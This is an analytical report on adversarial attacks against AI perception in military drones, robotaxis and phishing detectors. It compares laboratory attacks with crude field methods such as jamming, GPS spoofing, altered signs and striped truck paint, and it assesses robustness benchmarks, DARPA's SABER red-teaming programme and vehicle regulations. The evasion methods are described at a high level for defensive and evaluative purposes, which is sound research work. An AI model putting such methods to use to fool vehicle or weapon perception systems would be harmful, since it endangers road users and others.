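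At sea, a plain disguise may work better than an optimised pattern. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested adversarial patches on the hulls of drone boats in digital images. The patches hid a boat from the detector in at most 29% of attempts, and none of 420 configurations made a hostile boat look harmless. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have made attacking boats look harmless more simply, by using fishing boats and putting dummies on board. This requires no knowledge of any model and can also mislead human lookouts.

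### Why the paint may not help

Paint is a poor disguise for a truck if a person chooses the target, because an operator who sees a striped truck on the screen will easily recognise it. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, says that a human always authorises a strike. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026) also described battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators.

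The paint could still help earlier, while software is searching for targets, and Newdick also thinks this is probably its purpose. One operator can supervise several Hornets and may not watch every video closely, so the operator may never notice a truck that the software fails to mark. Once an operator has selected the truck, high-contrast stripes may even make it easier for the software to follow.

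Thermal cameras are another problem, because they detect engine heat rather than visible colours. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of RUSI added that much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

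The stripes might also give the trucks away. Newdick points out that developers could train drones to seek them out, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar and any striped vehicle would presumably be Russian. But a model trained too heavily on stripes could make dangerous mistakes. Marijan warns that it might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building.

Even one of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, and said only combat experience would show whether it did.

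### Repainting against retraining

Humphreys expects any particular pattern to have a "brief shelf life". Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, but Russia could then change the paint and they would have to retrain it again. In *Zebra Trucks*, the original Radio Free Europe report, Chapple also found that AI experts expected vivid patterns to stop working quickly.

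The developers may not need thousands of real photographs. Stein and colleagues used an AI editor to produce 1,080 artificial images of camouflaged vehicles. Adding some of them to the training data raised the detector's overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, without lowering its score on ordinary ones. The editor's first attempts at multi-spectral camouflage were poor, and training on them made the detector worse at recognising it. After the researchers adapted the editor using 14 real examples, the score rose above its original level. An image editor can probably imitate stripes well because they are a common pattern, but the researchers did not try them.

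Moore had already argued that if developers take six months to teach a model about tyres, Russia can put something else on the wings the next day, so the developers get very little benefit for a great deal of effort. Newdick applies this argument to the trucks, asking how hard it would be to keep up with an infinite variety of patterns.

The advantage depends on who can adapt faster. Suppose that Russia changes the pattern every T days, that each new pattern works until developers have updated the drones, and that this takes L days. The paint then works for this share of the time:

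share of time = L / T, or 100% if L is greater than T

If the paint pattern changed every month, it would always work against a model that took six months to retrain, and about 23% of the time against one that took a week. Moore concluded that the people using a model should be able to label new images and have it retrained quickly.

The calculation assumes that learning one pattern does not help a detector with the next, so it may overstate the painter's advantage. In Stein's study, training on images with plain black bars raised the detector's overall score on camouflaged vehicles by 5.8 points, even though the bars looked like no real camouflage. Developers could similarly train a model on trucks in many random patterns so that it learns to rely on shape. This might not always work, since the bars slightly reduced the score on multi-spectral camouflage.

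A new pattern also means repainting every truck, whereas developers can retrain a model once and copy it to every drone. Crews could avoid repainting by giving each truck a different pattern from the start. This would be easy with improvised patterns but harder with optimised ones, which someone has to compute and reproduce in the right colours.

### Whether painted trucks have survived better

No public evidence from June 2026 onwards seems to show that painted trucks have survived better or worse than plain ones.

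Measuring the paint's effect would require the number of trips and losses for painted and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. If drones destroyed 10% of plain trucks in a month and paint reduced this to 5%, a study would need about 430 trucks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The trucks should also be otherwise alike, because a unit that paints its trucks may also fit them with nets and jammers.

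Ukrainian strike videos cannot provide these figures, because they show the trucks that drones hit, not the ones that software overlooked. A video of a drone hitting a striped truck would prove that the paint does not always work, but it would not show that software had recognised the truck, because an operator might have picked it out by eye.

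## Why attackers seldom use the methods that laboratories test

Russia's striped trucks are among the few recorded field cases that seem to have been aimed at a machine-learning model, and even their stripes show no sign of being a computed pattern. Other attackers have jammed radios, broadcast false positions or put traffic cones on car bonnets. They may avoid laboratory methods because cruder ones cost less, reach more targets or suit their motives better. Some attackers may also use laboratory methods without anyone noticing, or makers may have fixed the weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

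### Cheaper ways to the same end

Justin Gilmer and four co-authors made the cost argument in 2018 in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which gave the attacker a randomly chosen input and allowed only a small change to it. They looked for real attackers who would face such limits and found no compelling example of one who needed the change to be unnoticeable.

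People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, can try to get past software that recognises the footage by cropping the video, because their viewers will put up with it. Someone trying to pass a guarded face-recognition checkpoint would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses that fool only the software. Knocking over a stop sign hides it from every model, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over.

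The attacker's choice can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of success to the attacker, p the chance of success and C the cost, including the risk of getting caught. A computed pattern is the better choice only if:

(p for the pattern − p for the crude method) × V > C for the pattern − C for the crude method

If the crude method works at least as often as the computed pattern, the left side is zero or negative, however much the attacker values success. The pattern then makes sense only if it takes less effort and risk overall. It might, because people notice a fallen sign and put it back up, whereas a subtle alteration could last longer and be easier to deny. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers may benefit from subtlety but don't think they depend on it.

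In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues similarly found that adversarial attacks meant to hide military equipment pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. One reason is that cheaper and more effective methods often exist. For example, an enemy who could alter images inside a military network could also do more destructive things there.

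The RAND researchers also list the knowledge an attacker needs as an obstacle, but their own experiment only weakly supports this. With full knowledge of the model, their attack reduced a simple CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. Without the training data or the model's design, it still reduced accuracy to 18%. The attack changed pixels directly, so the experiment didn't test the effects of paint, distance or weather. These are probably more serious obstacles, since only two of 30 combinations worked when researchers tried transferred patterns on commercial cars.

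### How phishers evade a learned detector

The best direct evidence about attackers' methods comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's web page to steal passwords. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the records of a commercial phishing detector for adversarial examples. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise features such as logos, so laboratory attacks could in principle work against it.

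In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the name. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades, and none seemed to require the gradient calculations used in laboratory attacks.

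The sample would miss a well-computed attack, because such an attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, and the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. The study therefore shows that crude evasion is common and at least partly effective, but not how rare computed evasion is. Apruzzese and colleagues told a conference in 2023 that they could not yet prove the claim in their paper's title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, but it cites their work and adds no new search for such evidence.

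Computed attacks should be easier for phishers than for someone beside a road, because phishers control every pixel of the page and don't have to deal with weather or viewing angle. If phishers still prefer blurred logos, we should expect crude methods to be even more common on roads.

One reason may be that fooling a single model often achieves little. Facebook's spam defence, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, has four layers that check for automated behaviour, illegitimate accounts, unusual activity and finally prohibited content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Tracking and sensor fusion similarly complicate an attack on a vehicle.

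Researchers also tend to measure the effort behind an attack in ways that matter little to attackers. In a 2021 contest to evade seven phishing detectors, the winning team made 320 queries, the third-placed entrant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982. By query count, the usual measure, the winners' attack took the least effort. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, partly because they chose to wait, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team probably automated most of its queries and may have spent little time on them. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

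### Reach

A jammer can affect every receiver within range that uses the jammed frequency, whatever software the vehicle runs. Jamming from Kaliningrad affected aircraft up to about 250 kilometres away. A patterned sign affects only the vehicles that pass it and have a vulnerable model. If 1,000 cars pass in a day, 5% of them have that model and the pattern works 90% of the time, the sign fools 45 cars.

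Jamming is also harder to counter with a software update, because retraining a model may help it recognise a new pattern but does not restore a lost radio signal.

Jamming's wide reach can be a disadvantage. Ukraine's own jamming brought down the drone in 3% of the flights that Jajcay recorded, and the enemy can locate a powerful transmitter more easily. An attacker with a single target may prefer a less conspicuous method.

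The difference in reach is also smaller when many vehicles run the same software. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis at once because they had the same driving errors. A pattern that fooled one of them would probably fool others that passed it, and the same applies to a large batch of identical drones.

### Motive

Few people gain anything by making a stranger's car miss a stop sign. Diverting a missile by interfering with its satellite navigation may save many lives, which helps explain why so much of this interference occurs in and around wars. Criminals do attack models when they can make money by doing so. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, cites losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system.

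Motive affects who attacks and how often, but the money and effort a method takes seem to explain much more about which one attackers choose. Phishers want money and Russia had strong reason to protect its bombers, yet phishers simply blur logos and Russia covered the bombers with tyres. *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that even for governments, the benefits of attacking machine-learning systems often do not outweigh the costs.

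Attackers' motives can change faster than technology. If someone found a reliable way to stop a robotaxi company's cars, extortion would become a reason to attack the cars.

### Attacks that nobody recognises

Incident databases list few incidents caused by adversarial examples, but an incident is listed that way only if somebody identified the cause. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The search term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

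MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, contained 33 case studies in September 2025. MITRE rates a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a malicious attacker has used it in a real incident (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025).

The ATLAS technique closest to a patterned sign is "physical countermeasures", which covers objects made to mislead a model or sensor. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists it as "demonstrated", which implies that ATLAS had recorded no malicious use of it. The only case linked to it there is a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own team deceived a commercial face identification service.

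MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS) does rate one related technique, obtaining ready-made software for adversarial attacks, as realized. But it includes tools designed for other purposes in this category, so the rating does not show that anyone computed an adversarial example.

Even cases described as "real-world" may involve no malicious attacker. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight such cases, mostly from ATLAS. Several were academic experiments or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the affected company.

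How many attacks could have happened without anyone recognising one? Suppose that investigators identify each attack with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that they miss all of N attacks is (1 − q)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when:

N ≈ 3 / q

If investigators recognise one adversarial attack in ten, a record with no confirmed cases is compatible with about 30 attacks, and if they recognise one in a hundred, with about 300. Nobody knows the true fraction, q. But if adversarial examples had fooled 1.5 million vehicles, matching the number of GPS losses in IATA's data, q would have to be about two in a million for no case to have been confirmed. Poor detection could easily hide some attacks, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that jamming dominates the record.

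Proving that an attack used an adversarial example is difficult even when the evidence survives. Apruzzese and colleagues had the phishing pages but could not be certain how the criminals had made them. If an attacker uses a sticker to fool a vehicle on the road, they may remove it before anyone investigates.

Investigators could learn more if the vehicle kept its original camera images. They could digitally replace a suspicious patch with a plain surface and run the images through the same model. If the error disappeared, the patch probably caused it. They could then test the patch with its original shapes but different colours. In the Fraunhofer tests on camouflage, changing the colours largely stopped optimised patterns from working. A patch that merely covered part of a sign should work in any colour.

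Armed forces also have reasons to keep quiet. An army with a pattern that works would not want the enemy to retrain its drones, and the enemy would not want to confirm that the pattern made its drones miss. Secrecy probably hides a disguise's effects better than its existence, since satellites and passers-by photographed the bombers and trucks. A laser attack, or a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage, would be much easier to keep secret.

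### Whether makers have already fixed the weaknesses

Publishing an attack can lead a company to improve its product. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers extracted a list of trusted text fragments from the anti-virus product Cylance. Adding these fragments to malicious files made the product classify the files as harmless. The company reportedly responded in part by making the model more robust.

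The evidence for vehicles is weaker. McAfee found that a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the speed-limit sign McAfee had altered with tape, but the test was very limited, and the maker might have improved the camera for other reasons. Newer lidars have features that protect them from injected points, but those features were meant to prevent interference between lidars. Of the 29 companies warned about FusionRipper, only one was reported to have started work on a fix.

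Companies may also have had little reason to act. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies that Raff and colleagues cite, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. A simple version of their cost model shows why. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Robustness is then worthwhile, before training costs, if:

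p × A > z

If a model has 95% accuracy and attackers target 1% of its inputs, a robust version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it performs worse overall. If attacks are much rarer, even a tiny loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit. The lack of attacks may therefore explain the lack of hardening, rather than the other way round.

Equal costs are a poor assumption for a vehicle, because an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most harm. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes:

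100 × p × (A − z) > (1 − p) × z

If A is 95% and the loss is one percentage point, robustness is worthwhile once about one input in 9,400 is an attack. If errors under attack and ordinary errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be about one in 95.

Researchers could test whether publishing attacks made vehicles safer by running old and new software on the same model of car, using both published attacks and equally strong unpublished ones. If the new software resisted only the published attacks, the maker had probably responded to them. Better resistance to both would suggest a general improvement. Dated engineering records and logs of failed attacks would also help. If hardening were the main reason for the lack of successful attacks, some attackers should have tried and failed.

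### How often attackers exploit known software flaws

Software security, unlike research on autonomous vehicles, has a long list of known weaknesses and data on which ones attackers use. The list consists of CVEs, numbered entries for publicly known flaws in particular products. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* analysed 237,687 CVEs and found that about 6% had ever shown signs of exploitation. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gives a range of 5% to 7%. CIO Dive reports a figure below 1%, but for a single year.

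Most exploited flaws also affect few organisations. Cyentia found that half of them never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% appeared in more than 10%.

A flaw's severity is a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit it. The usual severity score, CVSS, measures how bad the consequences could be on a scale from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days, as Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* explains. Cyentia found that, for the same amount of repair work, fixing flaws with CVSS scores of 9 or more covered 37% of the exploitation risk, while following EPSS covered 93%. The difference is large, though Cyentia produced the study with FIRST, which publishes EPSS, so independent confirmation would be useful.

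If attacks on vehicles followed the same pattern, attackers would use perhaps one published method in twenty, and laboratory success rates would not predict which one. The comparison is rough. A CVE describes a flaw in a product that people use, whereas most adversarial examples target academic models. Criminals can also copy an exploit for nothing and run it from another country, but somebody has to put a patterned sign beside the road. These differences should make the share of laboratory methods used against vehicles lower than 6%.

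Monitoring differs even more, because Cyentia had over 8.6 million observations of exploitation activity from a global network, while no comparable network monitors roads for adversarial patterns. Without such data, nobody can build an equivalent of EPSS for attacks on perception. A patch can also remove a software flaw completely, whereas retraining a vision model usually leaves it with other adversarial examples.

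### Cheaper expertise from AI

AI models can now do much of the work that once required a specialist, which should make computed attacks easier to produce. Software offers an early test of this. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws in that period. VulnCheck also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

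These figures suggest that a shortage of known flaws did not hold attackers back. But the 1.3% will probably rise, since half of the exploited flaws in Cyentia's study were not attacked for more than 139 days. The figure also leaves out flaws that criminals found with AI and did not report. Attackers may also be getting faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

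AI has already made it easier for researchers to design physical attacks. DiffSign used an image generator to make false traffic signs, and a 2026 study used an image editor to make vehicle camouflage. The researchers who tested commercial cars had to rebuild three attacks because the original teams had not released their code. A coding model could now do much of that work. But an attacker would still have to print the pattern, put it in place, test it on the right vehicle and avoid getting caught.

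AI tools that make adversarial patterns easier to design therefore matter most where crude methods fail. Someone who can put a bag over a stop sign has little reason to use such a pattern. It is more likely to be used against a drone that finds its target by camera, because jamming the drone's radio may no longer stop it. Even then, defenders can use nets, smoke or inflatable decoys instead, and the drone's developers can use the same AI tools to retrain its model.

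## How far a robustness score counts as evidence that a fielded system is safe

Developers usually run a robustness test after retraining a model to resist attacks, and a buyer or regulator may use the score to judge whether the vehicle is safe. The test can prove that the model has a weakness under the tested conditions, but failed attacks prove little about safety because a stronger attack may exist.

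An attack may also fail because the defence is difficult to test. Talluri cites a 2025 comparison in which the best AI agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real code. Talluri attributes the difference partly to complicated software libraries and versions, which make a defence harder to test but not harder to fool.

Verification software can sometimes rule out stronger attacks by proving that no change within a stated limit would alter the model's answer. But Talluri also cites a study that found bugs in three established verifiers. A proof also covers only the kind of change it was computed for, so a proof for shifts of up to 8/255 in each colour value does not cover a strip of black tape.

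### Rankings that depend on the attacks

Chance has little effect on the main benchmark scores. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 73.71% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The choice of attacks matters much more. The top two places in RobustBench seem to swap depending on whether the scores are based on AutoAttack alone or on every known attack. Talluri also cites a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

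In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Dai and co-workers tested 16 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, and ranked the defences separately by average and worst-case results. According to Talluri, the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, even where their average results had improved. The worst case depends heavily on the strongest attack allowed, so the defences may still work against weaker attacks.

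Talluri's own experiment used ten models from RobustBench, most of them trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Other attacks limited the total change instead, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. Averaged over several kinds of limit, robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points below the standard score. Under the worst kind, it was 23.5 points below. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but the results put that gap at 11.2.)

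These averages show that the standard score overstates robustness to other attacks, but they don't show that the models' ranking changes. Talluri does conclude that new attacks can reverse leaderboard rankings, so a buyer who expects one kind of attack should compare models under that kind.

### What a few runs can show

Tests on real vehicles have the opposite problem, because they are realistic but small. The calculation used earlier for the printed decal gives the highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n independent failures in a row:

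upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In the tests of hiding attacks on commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs, so any one of them could have a true success rate of up to 63%. Few of them probably have rates that high, because no combination gave mixed results. An attack with a 50% success rate would give mixed results in three runs 75% of the time.

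Two successes in 30 combinations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 22%, if the combinations are independent. They probably are not, since both successes hid the same sign from the same car. The patterns fooled one of the five sign-recognition functions, and counting functions instead of combinations widens the interval to 0.5%–72%. Even this wider interval assumes that the researchers chose the cars at random, which they did not.

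More runs on the same cars would help little. If results within a group of m runs have correlation ρ, then N runs are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The researchers made 90 runs in groups of three, and the results within each group were identical. The within-group correlation ρ is therefore 1, so the 90 runs provide only as much information as 90 / 3 = 30 independent runs. Testing more car models would reduce the uncertainty much faster than making more runs with the same models.

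### Why a better model may not reduce the risk

Even an exact attack success rate covers only one of the steps between an attempted attack and harm. The invented figures below show what can happen when developers halve a model's error under attack and attackers respond by jamming.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Attack defeats the model or radio | Vehicle then misbehaves | Harm follows | Harmful incidents per year |
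|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, original model | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Patterns, improved model | 100 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Jamming, improved model | 100 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1.0 |

The improved model halves the harm from patterns, but total harm returns to 1.0 if all the attackers switch to jamming. If they had been jamming from the start, improving the model would have made no difference.

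The improvement would still be worthwhile if jamming were too expensive or risky for some attackers. If half of them gave up instead of switching, the total would stay at 0.5.

### Miles without an attack

An operator might ignore laboratory scores and point to a long record without attacks. Suppose that successful attacks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

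λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If none of Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles included a successful attack on perception, the upper limit on the rate of such attacks would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles. At four million miles a week, that is up to about 2.3 attacks a year. But nobody knows that the number was zero, and if investigators would recognise only one such attack in ten, the limit rises to about 23 a year.

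The calculation assumes a constant rate, so it fails when attackers adapt. No number of robotaxi miles driven before 2023 could have shown that activists would soon disable dozens of the cars with traffic cones. Regular spoofing from Kaliningrad began within a few days in November 2024, so earlier flights without it were a poor guide to later ones.

Attacks are not independent either, since others can copy a pattern that works. The 3/n limit suits accidental failures better, because they don't become more common when someone discovers how to cause them. Even then, miles driven before a software change may be weak evidence of how safe the car is after it.

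### SABER, a military test of whole systems

DARPA, the US military's research agency, says on its *SABER* web page that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It concludes that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown, not that the attacks would fail. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's internals.

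SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is DARPA's 24-month programme to measure these risks. It will create a red team, a group that acts as the enemy, to attack autonomous vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model". SABER's red team may also attack the sensors, the flow of data and the model's training process.

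DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes laboratory results as a "large upper bound" on how well attacks work. This is reasonable for a particular attack, since the attacker's greater knowledge and control in the laboratory can only help, but the bound does not apply to attackers who use other methods.

The programme has two exercises. The sensors and aims in the table come from the call for proposals and from *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides presented to possible contractors.

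| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical camera, perhaps thermal |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise includes four week-long experiments. The red team starts with existing tools to establish a baseline, then uses newly developed ones in the third, sixth and ninth months. Under the call for proposals, the team gets no passwords or model weights in advance, but DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will try several levels of access, including white-box. Comparing the results could show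 how much less effective attacks are when the attacker doesn't know the model.

DARPA will measure the red team's effectiveness with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the three weights θ add to 1. The target is to raise effectiveness 40% above the baseline by the ninth month of each exercise.

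The formula includes time (T) and money (C), which matter to real attackers and which academic papers seldom report. But a higher score doesn't always mean a more harmful attack. Suppose the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.8, so effectiveness is 1.25. The team could reach the target of 1.75 by reducing the product of T and C from 0.64 to about 0.46, without changing P, the measure of how much the attack slows the vehicle. Anyone using the results to judge a vehicle's safety would need to see P separately.

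SABER also leaves out the most common attacks in the field record. Bastian's slides exclude traditional cyberattacks and electronic warfare unless they affect the AI. That would include corrupting a sensor that feeds the model but not just jamming a drone's control link. The exclusion makes some sense for the second exercise, because the drone has AI partly so it can complete its mission after losing contact with its operator.

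DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the earliest contracts made public date from February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, which runs for two years according to HigherGov, a database of US government contracts. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* records an award of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin the same month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts are worth up to about $12.6 million in total.

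If the programme's first month was February 2026, the first exercise began in June, and three of its four experiments were due by the end of November. No results seem to be public, and they may remain secret because exercise participants need security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

### What rules and standards ask for

Laws and standards for civil vehicles require much more than a robustness score. None of the three below sets a minimum robust accuracy.

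| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems | Not yet in application |
| UN Regulation 155 | A certified process for managing a vehicle's cybersecurity risks throughout its life | In force since 2021, and mandatory for all new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that AI in a road vehicle is safe enough | Published in December 2024, voluntary |

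Article 15 mentions adversarial examples and requires measures against them where appropriate. Talluri says the article would apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year when the Act is expected to take full effect.

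Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. It also leaves cars, civil aircraft and marine equipment mainly to their own safety laws, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds AI rules to those laws. A carmaker may therefore not have to satisfy Article 15 directly, and a benchmark score alone would not be enough to satisfy it.

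UN Regulation 155 covers more of the attacks that happen in the field. It lists false GNSS messages as a threat and requires manufacturers to monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. These reports could provide some of the incident data that researchers lack, but manufacturers do not have to publish them. The regulation also does not apply in the United States, where Waymo operates most of its cars.

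A robustness score fits most naturally under ISO/PAS 8800, where the manufacturer has to explain how each piece of evidence supports its safety argument. For a score, that would mean explaining why small pixel changes represent the dangers on the road, and what happens when the model is wrong. Talluri also mentions a draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing neural networks. This standard could make scores more comparable, but the manufacturer would still have to connect them to the vehicle's behaviour.

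### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. Tests cost little to run and harm nobody, so developers can repeat them for every software version. Developers can't rely on ordinary accuracy instead, because an undefended network can do well on normal images and fail on every attacked one.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that predict a car's path. The researchers ran three models on live data from an Audi Q8 at junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Without an attack, all three had average errors below 0.08 metres. Under the strongest attack, the error at the end of the predicted path often grew by more than five metres and sometimes by almost eight.

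This was a model-level test, because the predictions never controlled the car. The attack directly changed the software's internal description of the road, which someone at the roadside could not normally do. It could alter each number by 0.05, whatever the number measured. A shift of five centimetres in another car's position is trivial, but if the software records curvature per metre, a change of 0.05 would turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The eight-metre error is therefore a reason for concern about the models' sensitivity, but it does not estimate what would happen on a street.

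Benchmarks also let developers compare defences under the same conditions. Croce and colleagues write that researchers used to test new attacks on the same few public models, so some attacks may have worked well only on those. An earlier website collected claims about defences without running any standard attack on them. RobustBench supplied a common test and more than 80 models, and it also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. A large difference in robust accuracy is a good reason for a developer to choose the higher-scoring of two otherwise similar models.

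The strongest argument for benchmarks is that field data cannot show attacks that have not happened yet. Developers of camera-guided drones who wait for battlefield proof will learn about a weakness only when their drones begin to miss. The Texas experiments with false GPS signals revealed a similar danger in 2012, long before airliners encountered spoofing every day.

A low robustness score is useful evidence of a weakness, though the rest of the vehicle may compensate for it, but a high score is much weaker evidence of safety.

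### Tests that would predict better

A more predictive test would use the complete vehicle running the software customers will receive. Testers would count missed stops, wrong turns and unnecessary braking instead of misread images. They would also repeat each run without an attack and with an ordinary object of the same size, as Shrestha and colleagues did with decals.

The test should include several sensors and the conditions in which the vehicle depends on each of them. A drone may switch to navigating by camera only after jamming has disabled its GNSS, so testing its vision with GNSS working could miss the most important case. DARPA has told potential contractors that SABER's red team will have to consider effects on several sensors.

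Testers should spread their runs over many vehicle models. To show with 95% confidence that an attack fools fewer than 10% of models, they would need to test 29 randomly chosen models and have the attack fail on all of them, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. This would be expensive, but regulators could collect results from manufacturers that already run their own tests.

A red team should be free to adapt its attacks, with a fixed budget of time and money and permission to use tape, cones and jammers as well as computed patterns. An operator could infer from a result such as "no success after 500 hours and $50,000" what kind of attacker the vehicle can resist. The team should also keep some methods secret from the developers, who might otherwise defend only against the attacks they expect. It should repeat the tests after major software updates and whenever new tools make attacks much cheaper.

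Finally, researchers should make forecasts and check them against incidents. For example, they could estimate the chance that somebody will use an altered sign to stop a robotaxi in a particular city within a year. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not.

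It would take a long time to score forecasts of rare attacks usefully. If the chance of an attack is 2% per city per year, researchers would expect only one in 50 city-years. They could start with forecasts of more common events, such as blocked robotaxis, GPS losses and jammed drones. Operators would need to share incident records and keep sensor data from unexplained stops, or the forecasts would be scored against an incomplete record.

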